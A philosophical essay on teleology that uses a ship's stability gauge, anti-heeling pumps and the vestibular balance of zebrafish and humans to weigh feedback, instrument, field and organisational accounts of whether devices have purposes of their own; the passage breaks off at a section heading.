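# Whether a Measuring Device Has a Purpose of Its Own or Only Its Users' Purposes

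## The device, its users and the question

Teleology is the study of ends, goals and purposes. People use its vocabulary in ordinary speech and in science when they say that a knife is for cutting, that a heart is for pumping blood, or that bees huddle together to keep warm. Philosophers have long distinguished the purposes that people give to things, as when they make forks to eat with, from purposes that a thing might have in its own right. Aristotle held that living things have ends of their own, and that an acorn's end is to become an oak. In the seventeenth century, Francis Bacon and René Descartes wanted natural science to do without such ends, and many later philosophers have tried to restate claims about goals as claims about mechanisms. Scientists still talked about functions, and Tugby points out in *Teleology* (2024) that many of them consider functional explanations indispensable.

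A pressure gauge exists because it is useful to whoever reads it, but few people would conclude that the gauge itself has a goal. The question becomes harder once someone connects the gauge to a motor, and harder still when the gauge is compared with an animal, whose body is full of sensors that nobody installed.

### One gauge in three versions

An imaginary stability gauge on the bridge of a ship shows how far the ship has heeled, or tilted sideways, from a chosen angle. The simplest version is a passive dial. If the ship heels four degrees to port, the needle moves four degrees, and nothing else happens unless somebody looks. Another version adds an alarm that sounds when the ship heels past an angle that an officer has set. In the last version, a cable connects the same sensor to ballast pumps. When the ship leans, the pumps move water from the low side to the high side until the ship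 is level, whether or not anyone is watching the dial.

Real ships carry equipment of each kind. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets out what electronic tilt sensors are for in its *Performance Standards for Electronic Inclinometers* (2013). They support decisions on board that keep the ship out of danger, and they help investigators after an accident. A single sensor therefore has two groups of users with different purposes. The standards require the angle to be accurate to within one degree or 5 per cent of the reading, whichever is greater. The instrument must also check its own components and show the user whether its reading is valid, but an alarm is optional.

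The pump version exists too and is called an anti-heeling system. Marine Insight's *What is Anti-Heeling System on Ships?* describes how a sensor sends the control panel the ship's angle relative to upright, and the system transfers water to the other side to compensate. Herdzik (2016), in *Utilization of Anti-Heeling Systems on Vessels and Chosen Malfunctions During Their Exploitation*, explains that crews rely on it mostly while loading cargo, when uneven weight would otherwise tip the ship. Icebreaker crews use the same kind of system for the opposite effect, heeling the ship regularly from side to side so that it does not stick in the ice. Herdzik also gives a technical error in the anti-heeling system as the main reason the *Repubblica di Genova*, a 216-metre ship, rolled slowly onto its side in dock at Antwerp on 8 March 2007 while loading cars and containers.

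### The balance organ of the inner ear

Vertebrates also have a tilt sensor. The otolith organs of the inner ear contain tiny crystals of calcium carbonate, set in a layer of jelly on top of hair cells. When the head tilts, the crystals shift and deform the hair cells, which changes the signal to the brain. Sideways acceleration has the same effect, so the organ's signal alone does not distinguish a tilt from a sideways acceleration, as *Ocular Counter Rolling in Astronauts After Short- and Long-Duration Spaceflight* (2018) explains. Sideways acceleration can also affect ships' tilt instruments, and the IMO specifies that accelerations of up to 0.8 times the pull of gravity should not unduly affect the reading.

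Fish show most clearly what an animal does with the signal. Sugioka, Tanimoto and Higashijima (2023), in *Biomechanics and neural circuits for vestibular-induced fine postural control in larval zebrafish*, put young zebrafish in a small chamber in the dark, tilted the chamber and filmed them. The fish rolled with the chamber and came back upright within a few seconds, even when they did not swim. They did this by bending their bodies slightly near the swim bladder. The bend shifts the centre of mass further sideways than the centre of volume, because the gas in the bladder is much lighter than the rest of the fish. Gravity and buoyancy then act along different lines and together turn the fish upright. When the researchers deflated the bladder, the fish still bent but mostly stayed tilted, at a median of about 16 degrees after four seconds. The researchers also traced the nerve pathway from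 a balance centre in the hindbrain, through a relay further forward in the brain, down the spinal cord and out to muscles close to the swim bladder.

The fish closely resembles the pump version of the ship. Both right themselves in water by shifting weight relative to buoyancy in response to a signal from a tilt sensor. In land animals, the signal goes through more processing. Because the head can tilt while the body stays upright, neurons in the brainstem combine signals from the inner ear and neck before driving the reflexes that keep the animal balanced, according to *Medial and lateral vestibulospinal projections to the cervical spinal cord* (2025). Added body weight also strengthens the postural response to inner-ear signals in standing people, according to earlier findings cited in *The Vestibular Drive for Balance Control Is Dependent on Multiple Sensory Cues* (2019).

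The obvious difference lies in who benefits. The ship's sensor serves the crew, the owners and anyone with cargo on board. The otolith organ serves the animal it is part of, and nobody has to read it. Sugioka and colleagues remark that keeping posture is important for survival in many animals, so a fish that cannot right itself may well lose more than its balance. (The gauge would go down with the ship, too, which is one reason why the contrast needs more argument than it first seems to.)

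### Tilt, stability and the reference

None of these sensors measures stability. Heel is an angle, whereas stability is a ship's tendency to return upright after being pushed over. For small angles, naval architects express stability as the metacentric height, the distance from the ship's centre of gravity up to its metacentre. The metacentre is the point through which buoyancy acts when the ship leans slightly. The larger the metacentric height, the harder buoyancy pushes the ship back. *Stemming the Tide* (National Research Council, 1996) explains that when this height is zero, a ship that is pushed over stays at its new angle until another force moves it. Such a ship can still lie upright at the quay, so the needle can show zero heel even though the ship has no tendency to right itself.

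A crew can get more out of the gauge by timing the roll. IMO's *Adoption of the International Code on Intact Stability, 2008* (2008) contains an approximate formula:

T = 2CB / √GM

Here T is the time of one full roll in seconds, B is the ship's breadth and GM its metacentric height, both in metres, and C is a number that depends on the ship's proportions. For a ship 100 metres long at the waterline, 20 metres wide and 8 metres deep in the water, C is about 0.39. A metacentric height of 2.25 metres then gives a roll of roughly 10 seconds, and a height of 1 metre gives one of about 15.5 seconds, so the less stable ship rolls more slowly. In calm water the dial would show the same reading for both.

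Even the metacentric height shows whether a ship is stable enough only once somebody has set a minimum. IMO requires at least 0.15 metres for cargo and passenger ships and recommends at least 0.35 metres for single-deck fishing vessels. A value of 0.2 metres therefore meets the minimum for a freighter but is below the one recommended for a single-deck trawler. IMO also limits heel. Passengers who crowd to one side may not heel the ship by more than 10 degrees, and a steady wind from the side should not heel it by more than 16 degrees, or less if the deck edge would come too near the water. Accordingly, IMO uses "stability instrument" to mean one that shows whether a particular ship meets the requirements in its own stability booklet, which its flag state must approve.

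A control system compares what it senses with a state that engineers call the reference value. For all three versions of the gauge, it is easy to find out who supplies this value. With the dial, the maker marks zero for a level ship, and the officer who reads it judges which angles are dangerous. With the alarm, the officer sets the angle in advance. Herdzik gives the example of a warning at 10 degrees and, depending on the master's orders, a halt to all operations at 15. With the pumps, the designer or the crew chooses upright as the state to restore, but on an icebreaker the crew choose a different state.

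The fish is a harder case. Gravity gives it the direction of down, as it does for the ship, but does not determine that a fish should hold its back upwards, and no officer enters that setting. In people the reference even moves. In *Non-invasive Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Parietal Cortex Alters Postural Adaptation*, Young, Parikh and Layne (2020) had fifteen young adults stand with their eyes closed for five minutes on a surface sloping at 10 degrees, and then on level ground, where they tended to lean forward. In the sessions with sham brain stimulation, they took 97 seconds on average to return to their earlier stance, and two had not done so after five minutes. A weak current through the posterior parietal cortex, a brain region that combines signals from several senses, cut the greatest lean by roughly 30 per cent. Young and colleagues conclude that the region helps to update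 a person's internal representation of vertical. They inferred the representation from posture, in a small group, but a reference that shifts with experience and then drifts back would explain the result well.

So the body sets and resets its own reference, at least in the sense that this happens inside the body. It is unclear whether "own" means more than that. Someone could argue that natural selection fixed the posture a fish returns to, much as an engineer fixed the angle the pumps return to, and that neither the fish nor the pumps chose it.

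### Goals, functions, purposes and regulation

Tugby uses "goal" to mean an end that a system acts to bring about. The outward sign of a goal is goal-directed behaviour, which tends to reach or keep a certain state despite disturbances. The zebrafish and the ship with pumps both show this behaviour. The passive dial does not, because its needle would follow the ship's tilt even if the ship capsized. The alarm falls somewhere between the two because it detects a departure from the chosen state, but only the crew can correct that departure.

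A function is what a part or device is for, as distinct from everything else it does. Tugby's example is the metal strip in a thermostat, whose function is to gauge temperature. Likewise, the function of the sensor in the pump version is to gauge heel, though it also draws current and takes up space on the bridge. A function sets a standard that the thing can fail to meet. The anti-heeling system malfunctioned when it helped to capsize the *Repubblica di Genova*, whereas an icebreaker's system is working properly when it tilts the ship. Because the ship leans in both cases, one has to know what the system is for to tell failure from success.

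"Purpose" is the loosest of these words. A derived purpose is one that a thing has because someone made it or uses it for an end, and all three versions of the gauge have one. An own goal would belong to the system itself and not only to its maker or user. An ascribed goal is one that a description attributes to a system, whether or not the system has it. None of these requires the system to have a mind. Tugby assumes that scientists who explain things by their functions are not implying that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent.

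Finally, regulation is control by which a system changes how it works when conditions change. An ordinary anti-heeling system controls the ship's heel but keeps comparing it with the same setting, and the crew switches the system to rocking when the ship reaches the ice. The volunteers on the slope adjusted themselves. But an engineer could build a controller that resets its own target, so regulation in this sense does not by definition separate animals from machines.

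### Two questions and five views

One question is whose purpose it is, and the candidates include the maker, the user and the system itself. Another is whether the system has that purpose no matter who describes it, or whether the purpose depends on how people talk about the system.

Using a thing and describing it are different acts, so whether the gauge's purpose belongs only to its users is a separate question from whether that purpose exists only in our descriptions. People often confuse the two, moving from "the gauge is only useful to us" to "its purpose is only in our heads". Someone may hold that the gauge's purpose belongs entirely to the crew and that this is a plain fact, which a visitor who took the dial for a clock would get wrong. Someone else may hold that the fish has goals as truly as anything does, but that "goal" is a term in our descriptions and not a feature of the world.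 In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, an early classic on self-correcting machines, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) moved between the two questions within a page. They defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", which brings in an interpreter, and then called some machines "intrinsically purposeful", which seems to leave the interpreter out.

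Five views give different answers for the gauge and the fish. On the feedback view, which Rosenblueth and colleagues made famous, a machine has a goal of its own when the gap between its present state and a target state steers what it does. On the instrument view, a device has only the purposes of its makers and users, however well it corrects itself. This view draws on a contrast between artefacts whose purpose comes from outside and organisms that appear purposive in themselves. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds this contrast throughout the debate. On the organisational view, organisms set their own goals because their parts produce and maintain one another, which defenders of the view call organisational closure. On the selection view, a thing's purpose is whatever its predecessors did that explains why it is there now. On the observer view, a pump or a fish has a goal only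 relative to someone who describes it as having one.

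## The view that feedback gives a machine a goal of its own

The feedback view came out of weapons research in the Second World War. As Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, in which the gap between the actual and the intended state drives a correction. Engineers had long used negative feedback in thermostats and steam engines. In 1943 Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth applied the same analysis to machines, animals and people.

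### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues studied an object by comparing what goes in with what comes out, and deliberately ignored how it works inside. They called any change of an object relative to its surroundings "behavior" and then divided behaviour step by step:

- Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if all the energy comes from outside, as when somebody throws a stone.
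- Active behaviour is either purposeful or random.
- Purposeful behaviour has feedback if signals from the goal guide it while it is going on. A snake's strike at a frog has none, because it is over before news of the frog's movements could reach the snake's muscles.
- Behaviour with feedback is either predictive or not. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be.

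The pump version of the gauge is active, purposeful, guided by feedback and not predictive. It would become predictive if its controller also measured how fast the ship was rolling and started the pumps early. Rosenblueth and colleagues used "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour with feedback. The error at each moment causes the next correction, so a machine can be teleological in this sense and fully deterministic, without any future event acting on the present.

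The difficult step is distinguishing purposeful from random behaviour. The distinction rests on the words "may be interpreted" in the definition of purposeful behaviour, which Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted might seem too vague to be useful. They defended it by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses to drink, not which muscles to contract, and the movements follow automatically. They took the purpose of such an act to be a physiological fact, not an arbitrary interpretation. That may be true of people, but it does not settle anything about machines, which make no such decisions.

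Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used examples to reject the idea that every machine is purposeful. Designers make a roulette wheel so that it favours no result. Clockmakers have a purpose in mind, and a clock runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend towards any final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but it works just as well when somebody fires it at random. They called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful" because signals from the target steer it.

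Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, objects that a roulette wheel does have a purpose, because its makers want random numbers from it and would regard a wheel that failed to produce them as an expensive mistake. This is right, but that purpose is derived from the makers. Rosenblueth and colleagues were asking whether the machine's own movements tend towards some state, and a maker's purpose does not guarantee that. By their standard, only the pumps are in the same class as the torpedo. The dial on the bridge is passive, because the leaning ship moves its needle. The alarm has its own power supply, but its horn does not affect the angle that set it off.

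### The pumps in numbers

Suppose that a crane is loading containers onto one side of the ship, and that the ship would lean another 2 degrees every minute if the pumps were off. Let x be the tilt, r the reference value, d the disturbance from the crane, and k the gain, which is the share of the gap between x and r that the pumps remove each minute. Every minute the tilt then changes by

d − k(x − r)

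With d = 2, k = 0.5 and r = 0, a ship that starts upright leans 2 degrees after one minute. In the next minute the crane adds 2 degrees and the pumps take away 1, which makes 3. After that come 3.5 and 3.75 degrees, and the ship settles at 4, where the pumps take away exactly what the crane adds. In general the ship settles at a distance of d/k from the reference. If the officer sets r to 10, the same pumps working against the same crane bring the ship to 14 degrees. (On a real ship the tank on the low side would eventually run dry.)

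A higher gain shrinks the remaining gap, but each minute's correction multiplies the distance from the resting angle by 1 − k, so when k is above 2 the pumps overshoot further every time. With k = 2.5 and r = 0, the ship goes from upright to 2 degrees, then −1, 3.5, −3.25 and 6.875. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in a machine that chases a moving light and in patients with disease of the cerebellum, at the lower back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the main job of the cerebellum is to control this kind of feedback. The comparison is some of the best support for their view, because it concerns how bodies and machines fail and not only what people call them when they work.

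### A reference that users can reset

When the officer changed r from 0 to 10, the resting angle moved by exactly 10 degrees, and nothing else about the machine changed. Many household devices work like this. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's book *The Things We Do*, uses the flush toilet as an example. A float closes the valve when the tank is full enough, and anyone can change the final water level by moving the float along its arm.

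One could argue that a feedback device's goal belongs to its user. *A Matter of Time* (2026) contrasts a machine, whose goal a designer assigns, with a living system, whose most basic goal comes from its own organisation. Von Glasersfeld also says that the user always sets the reference in such devices, but he is still willing to call maintaining that state the purpose "in" the mechanism, based on distinctions by the cybernetician Gordon Pask.

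Users' ability to reset r shows where its value came from, not that r is outside the machine. Once the officer has entered 10, that setting controls the pumps even if she goes off watch, forgets it or changes her mind. Outsiders can also change a person's reference. Young and colleagues had volunteers stand on a slope and found that the volunteers leaned forward afterwards. Nobody would conclude from this that the volunteers' posture belonged to the researchers.

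Most of the volunteers, however, drifted back to their earlier stance within minutes, whereas the ship will stay near 14 degrees until somebody turns the setting back. An engineer could add a second controller that returns r to zero after a while, but somebody would have chosen zero as that controller's reference. However many controllers the engineer adds, a person chooses the last setting. The feedback view therefore supports saying that a machine has its own goal in the sense that a state inside it steers what it does, but not in the stronger sense that the machine is the source of that state. Critics such as the philosopher Hans Jonas think that purpose requires more than feedback can supply.

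### The compass needle

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, examined the 1943 definitions one by one. He noticed, for example, that under them a perfectly still object counts as "behaving" if other things move around it. He restated negative feedback as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose that behaviour. His best-known example is the needle of a magnetic compass, which swings back to north from any position it is knocked into. If returning to a final state is the sign of purpose, the needle seems to be as purposeful as the torpedo.

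Rosenblueth and Wiener answered in the same year. According to von Glasersfeld, who quotes their reply, they classed the needle's behaviour as passive but thought it "desirable" to regard its motions as purposeful, with the final resting position as the goal. Tugby notes that they also accepted a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful.

These concessions conflict with the classification of 1943, in which only active behaviour could be purposeful, so a needle that is both passive and purposeful has no place in it. If the needle has a goal, so do many other things. A ship with a positive metacentric height rights itself after a push, with no sensor and no pump, so the bare hull would have the goal of floating upright. The simplest kind of tilt dial has a weighted pointer that hangs straight down however the ship leans. That pointer would also have a goal, one unrelated to keeping the ship level.

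Von Glasersfeld thinks the compass is a misleading example. He argues that the external magnetic field determines where the needle comes to rest as completely as the wind determines the direction of a weathervane. A feedback device responds instead to the relation between the signal it receives and a reference value inside it, so the same signal does not always produce the same response. For example, when the ship tilts 5 degrees, the pumps push it back towards upright if the reference value r is 0, but lean it further if r is 10. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* similarly contrasts a system that at least appears to choose its direction with a leaf that goes wherever the wind blows it.

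The surrounding field does not completely determine where the needle settles, because a needle with its magnetic poles reversed settles facing the other way in the same field. The mathematics of returning does not separate the two cases either, since the formula for the pumps roughly fits a well-damped needle if r stands for magnetic north. The needle differs from the pumps because no part of it receives a signal about its direction and compares that signal with a stored value. This is a good reason to treat the pumps differently, but finding it requires looking inside the object, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had ruled out. Von Glasersfeld's reply therefore saves the feedback view by giving up the purely behavioural method that came with it.

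### Nagel's and Sommerhoff's conditions

Other philosophers tried to state what a whole system must be like to be goal-directed. Gerd Sommerhoff, who wrote on theoretical biology, regarded goal-directedness as an objective property that observers can discover by watching a system over time, without assuming that it has hidden mental states (*A Sharper Image*, 2020). Von Glasersfeld retells Sommerhoff's observation about a rat that has learned its way through a maze. If someone floods the maze, the rat swims to the food. It has never made those movements there before, so a list of the movements it learned would leave out the destination, which stayed the same.

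The philosopher Ernest Nagel built on this work. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) briefly defines his two main conditions for goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. Nagel described a system as a set of parts, each in some state. When a change in one part would take the system out of its goal state, the other parts change to keep it there. The more kinds of change the system can make up for, the more goal-directed it is.

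A marble in a bowl appears to meet both conditions, since it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side and returns after a push. Nagel did not want to count it as goal-directed, so he added a condition, with roots in Sommerhoff's work, that the states of the relevant parts must be independent of one another. His example was James Watt's steam engine governor, in which spinning weights swing outwards as the engine speeds up and reduce the flow of steam. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the weights; the connection makes them work together. Nothing can be disconnected in the marble's case, because the laws of motion fix both the force that displaces it and the force that brings it back.

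The pumps pass this test because, if the cable is cut, any angle of heel is compatible with any pump speed. The dial and the alarm fail because neither compensates for anything. But they pass as parts of a larger system that includes an officer who sees the needle at 5 degrees and starts the pumps by hand. Rosenblueth and Wiener had made a similar comparison in 1950, in a passage Cziko's chapter quotes. They imagined a car chasing a man to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a driver or a mechanism was steering.

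Nagel held that a thing has a function if it contributes to a goal of some system, even if the thing has no goal itself. Tugby gives coat pegs as an example. Nagel's account also fits the dial, which helps the officer and the ship to stay level but has no goal of its own. Nagel didn't mean much by a goal, since he thought that scientists could in principle replace all talk of goals with descriptions of mechanisms, and that the choice between the two was mostly one of emphasis.

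Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics, excludes the marble for a different reason. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) reports his proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that it can still reach the state it tends towards after being disturbed. He limits this to systems far from equilibrium, roughly those that need a continuing flow of energy. A marble at the bottom of a bowl needs none, while the pumps have to keep working for as long as the crane does. However, the restriction also excludes Lenia, a computer simulation whose moving patterns meet many of the usual criteria but have no obvious energy variable. This suggests that the energy condition may be more a way to get the intuitive answer about marbles than a part of what goals are.

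### Goals that a system does not reach

Both Nagel's conditions and the 1943 definition have trouble with machines that fail to reach their goals. Tugby gives the example of a missile that follows a decoy, whose goal is still to destroy the target although its behaviour does not lead there. The ship with pumps has a milder form of the same problem, because it never reaches its reference while the crane is working. Someone who inferred the goal from the angle at which the ship settles would say it was 4 degrees. They could not correct this mistake from the resting angle alone, because with k = 0.5 the ship also rests at 4 degrees if r is 3 and the disturbance is 0.5 degrees a minute, or if r is 4 and there is no disturbance.

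Tugby shows in detail why the obvious remedy, identifying the ship's goal by what it would do in other circumstances, is less safe than it looks. On this test, upright is the goal because the ship would return to upright if the crane stopped. Tugby's examples resemble ones from a debate about properties such as fragility, although critics of Nagel and others had raised similar cases about goals at least a decade earlier. In one of Tugby's cases, a cat waiting at a mousehole has the goal of catching a mouse, but it would not catch one because its owner would distract it with salmon the moment a mouse appeared. Similarly, if the ship's crew always switch off the pumps when the crane stops, the ship would stay at 4 degrees if loading ended, even though the pumps have been working towards zero all along.

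Another remedy is to say that the goal is whatever the system represents inside itself. The philosopher Frederick Adams took this view in 1979, pointing to the position of a thermostat's dial. Tugby doubts that anything as simple as a thermostat can literally represent a temperature to itself. He prefers to treat goal-directedness as a real power of the system that no description of mechanisms can replace. A less ambitious answer seems enough for the pumps, though. An engineer can find the stored setting, measure it and check that the pumps respond to the difference between it and the sensor's signal. The setting is 0 and not 4, whether or not it counts as a representation, and it remains 0 when the crew switch the pumps off.

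### Powers's test for a controlled variable

William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, developed a way of finding the reference without opening the control box. His main idea, found throughout the papers in *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), is that behaviour controls perception. A control system varies its actions as much as it has to in order to keep what it senses close to its reference.

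In Powers's test, an observer guesses which quantity a system is controlling, disturbs that quantity, and works out how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance. If it moves much less, the observer looks for the action opposing the disturbance, then checks that the system has to sense the quantity to control it. In the ship's case, the crane would produce 20 degrees of heel in ten minutes with the pumps off, but with them on the ship heels just under 4. If the crane then loads the other side at the same rate, the ship settles 4 degrees the other way. The midpoint between the two angles is the reference, so the observer can find the officer's setting without asking the officer. With r at 10, the ship would settle at 14 and 6 degrees, and the midpoint would be 10.

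The dial fails the test because the ship with only a dial heels the full 20 degrees. So does the ship with an alarm, unless somebody hears the alarm and acts. A steady push moves the marble exactly as far as its weight and the slope of the bowl predict, so there appears to be no extra resistance. But an observer who left the bowl out of the calculation would find plenty of resistance, and one who included the pumps in the ship's calculation would find none. The result depends on what the observer leaves out. The check on sensing is more decisive, because blocking the signal from the ship's tilt sensor ends the control, whereas the marble has no sensor to block.

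The test also shows that the pumps control the sensor's reading and not the ship. If the sensor reads 3 degrees too high and no crane is at work, the pumps will bring the reading to zero and hold the ship 3 degrees over to the other side, which nobody on board wants. Rosenblueth and Wiener, replying to Taylor, mentioned a more serious case, which Tugby cites, of a weapon whose workings direct it at innocent people against its designer's intentions. These cases are the strongest evidence for the feedback view, because the machine works towards a state that its makers and users don't want. A defender of the instrument view can answer that they are simply malfunctions. That is also true, but to call them malfunctions is to judge them by what the machine should have done, and predicting what it will do still requires the reference and the faulty reading.

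### Direction from an external field

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, look outside an object for the source of its goal, whereas the accounts discussed so far look progressively further inside the machine. They agree that plasticity and persistence are the signs of goal-directedness, but they attribute both to a large structure surrounding the object, which they call a field. For example, a sea turtle finds the beach where it hatched by following the earth's magnetic field, which directs it back wherever it strays. The turtle needs its brain for this, but Babcock and McShea hold that only the field directs it.

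Babcock and McShea use "field" broadly. A chemical gradient that directs cells in an embryo is a field, and so is the whole mosquito population of the Alaskan Arctic, which surrounds a caribou herd as it moves away from the densest mosquitoes. They admit that this use looks permissive but reply that the concept of a mechanism is no less permissive.

Von Glasersfeld excluded the compass needle because an external field determines where it points, but on their account that is a reason to include it. They accept that a ball in a bowl is also goal-directed, though only minimally because it is so simple, and the same reasoning covers the weighted pointer of a tilt dial. This position is consistent if goal-directedness comes in degrees, as Nagel also thought, but it means that having a goal is not a special property.

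One of Babcock and McShea's own examples raises a doubt about whether the field does all the directing. Dung beetles roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles do not steal it. In experiments at night, the beetles lost their way when small shields on their heads hid the sky, but kept to a straight line when they could see the Milky Way. Babcock and McShea conclude that the Milky Way guides the beetle. But Powers's test also requires blocking a sense and watching control break down, and he would say that the beetle is controlling its view of the sky. The experiment shows that the beetle needs both the stars and its eyes, but not which of them supplies the goal.

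With the pumps, gravity is the field the sensor uses to detect which way is down, and the system would not work without it. But gravity was the same when the ship settled at 4 degrees and when it settled at 14, so the difference came from the setting in the control box. The same objection holds for *Field goals* (2022), which applies the field account to an autonomous car that satellite signals guide to a waypoint. The car uses the signals to calculate its position, but they do not determine its destination.

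Babcock and McShea have a possible answer. They require a field to be outside the thing it guides, but not outside the whole organism, so hormones can direct a tissue within the body. By the same reasoning, the setting in the control box could be a field for the pumps even though it is inside the ship. In a later chapter, *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024), they separate goal-directedness from self-directedness and make the degree of agency depend on how many fields an agent has inside it and how deeply these are nested. The ship with pumps would then be goal-directed and very slightly self-directed, and a zebrafish would rank far higher on the same scale.

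## The view that an instrument has only its users' purposes

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that a machine's purpose always belongs to a person, such as whoever chose the setting in the ship's control box, and never to the machine. He argued this in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), ten years after Rosenblueth and colleagues called a target-seeking torpedo intrinsically purposeful. Sachs explains in *Naturalized Teleology*, a draft paper from 2022, that Jonas objected to the claim that the principles behind a guided missile also explain how animals behave and even how people think. Jonas did not question cybernetics as a branch of engineering.

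### Jonas's argument about machines

Jonas argues that when a machine misses a goal, the goal is its users', because the machine has none of its own. If a torpedo misses a ship, for example, the people who fired it do not get what they wanted, but nothing has gone wrong for the torpedo.

Rosenblueth and colleagues had excluded the clock from purposeful machines because its movement does not tend towards any final condition. Jonas replies that a clock left alone runs down, so it does have a final condition. But nobody would say that a clock's purpose is to stop, so a final condition is not the same thing as a goal. To find out which of a machine's states is its goal, one has to know what people want from it.

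He then looks for the goal inside the torpedo. A sensor picks up a signal from the target, the signal changes a current, and the current moves the rudder. Each part reacts to the part before it, and none of them aims at the target.

Suppose that a human pilot steers the torpedo instead. Now someone on board does aim at the target, but the purpose is the pilot's and the torpedo is only the instrument. If the pilot leaves, the torpedo has no purpose of its own. If an engineer then installs an automatic regulator in the pilot's place, Jonas sees no reason to think that the regulator or the torpedo as a whole acquires one. The regulator is another mechanical part. Jonas adds, in Sachs's reconstruction, that it can no more resist the rise of entropy, the general drift from order to disorder, than the rest of the machine can.

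Even with a pilot on board, a torpedo and its pilot together serve the purpose of the commander who sent them out. That purpose would be the same whether the pilot steered out of loyalty, for money or from fear. Jonas concludes that the cyberneticists confused "serving a purpose", as a torpedo or a spoon does, with "having purpose", as the commander does.

### Parts, wholes and the missing pilot

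Even if no part of a torpedo has a purpose, the whole torpedo might. Every steel plate in a ship's hull would sink on its own, but the ship floats. Reasoning from the parts to the whole would also imply that animals have no purposes. In the zebrafish, no hair cell, nerve relay or muscle aims at keeping the fish upright, since each only responds to the signals that reach it. Jonas certainly did not want to conclude that fish have no purposes. He thought that an organism has them because it needs things, above all a constant supply of matter to go on existing, and that a torpedo needs nothing. This may be a good reason to treat the two differently, but it is a claim about the whole fish and the whole torpedo, and examining the torpedo's parts does not support it.

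Jonas needs to show that a torpedo must have a purposive part to have a purpose, but the story of the pilot shows only that having such a part is enough. When the pilot leaves, the torpedo loses both a person who wants something and the connection between the target's position and the rudder. It then runs straight on, as the feedback view predicts. Once the regulator restores the connection, the torpedo turns after its target again. Jonas thinks the purpose has not returned, his opponents think it has, and nothing else in the story settles the disagreement.

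The pilot's ability to take the purpose to another ship does not show that the purpose belongs to the pilot. An engineer can unplug the ship's control box while it is set to 10 degrees and carry it to a sister ship, which will then lean to 10 degrees. If portability showed who owned the purpose, the box would own one.

Jonas faces a further problem because the pilot serves the commander's purpose and still has purposes of his own, so the torpedo's serving someone else's purpose doesn't show that it has no goal. Jonas needs an independent reason to distinguish the torpedo from the pilot, and the only one left is that the pilot needs, wants and cares about things. Sachs takes the crux of the critique to be that feedback may be necessary for the purposes of living things but is not sufficient, because it leaves out why anything matters to the animal.

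The point about failure is a version of the same claim. Jonas is right that only people are worse off when a torpedo misses. But the pumps with the faulty sensor miss the crew's goal and still bring the sensor's reading to its reference value. A defender of Jonas would say that only the crew has a goal, because only the crew cares about the outcome.

### Designing a device and using it

If machines get their purposes from people, a device's purpose could come from someone designing it for an end, using it for an end, or simply valuing what it does. On most ships, the designer, the user and the person who benefits want much the same thing from a gauge, so it is easy to overlook that their aims could differ.

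Some philosophers hold that an artefact is what its original maker intended it to be, as Koslicki summarises their position in *Author-Intention-Based Accounts of Artifacts and Prototype Production*. Karen Neander gave a related account of functions in 1991. She held that a thing has a function if its designer believes or hopes it will have a certain effect and selects it for that reason.

Such accounts work well for inventions. Artiga points out in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that the first zip already had the function of joining two pieces of clothing. A thing can even have a function that nothing has ever performed. Artiga's examples include the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet that people wear for protection from the evil eye, and a time machine that a man claimed in 2013 to have invented.

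On Neander's account, users can give an object a function just as designers can. If someone hammers in a nail with the heel of a shoe, the heel has the function of driving nails on that occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if intentions alone create functions, it is hard to explain the difference between what shoes are for and what somebody once did with one.

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, explain the difference through what they call use plans. A use plan is a series of actions that someone takes to reach a goal and that involves handling objects, such as filling a filter with ground coffee and pouring in water. An officer's plan for the dial might be to read it every few minutes during loading and to stop the crane at 15 degrees. On their theory, she can justifiably say that the dial has the function of showing heel, relative to this plan,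 if

- she believes that the dial can show heel,
- she believes that the plan works partly because the dial can do so,
- she can justify both beliefs, for example from a manual or a test, and
- she learned the plan, and that its designer held these beliefs, from somebody else, or she designed it and has told others.

The dial also takes up space on the bridge, but that is not why the plan works, so it is not one of the dial's functions. Houkes and Vermaas call a use proper if society has made its plan standard, typically because recognised designers produced the plan. This is why a screwdriver is not a paint-can opener, although people open cans with screwdrivers.

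Other philosophers stress that people copy useful things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beth Preston holds that intentions themselves depend on this copying, because people can intend to put a plate under a potted plant only in a culture that has both. Artiga combines the two approaches. In a paradigm case, people have reproduced a type of thing partly because of an effect it has, and someone in control designs, produces or uses a particular one to bring about that effect. Even Fred Dretske, who traced the functions of sense organs to natural selection, thought that gauges get theirs from the people who design and use them. John Searle, who holds that all functions depend on observers, puts the functions of tools in a separate category.

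These theories disagree about amulets and shoe heels, but all can explain how a dial comes to have the function of showing a ship's heel, and none implies that the dial has a goal.

### The marble in the bowl

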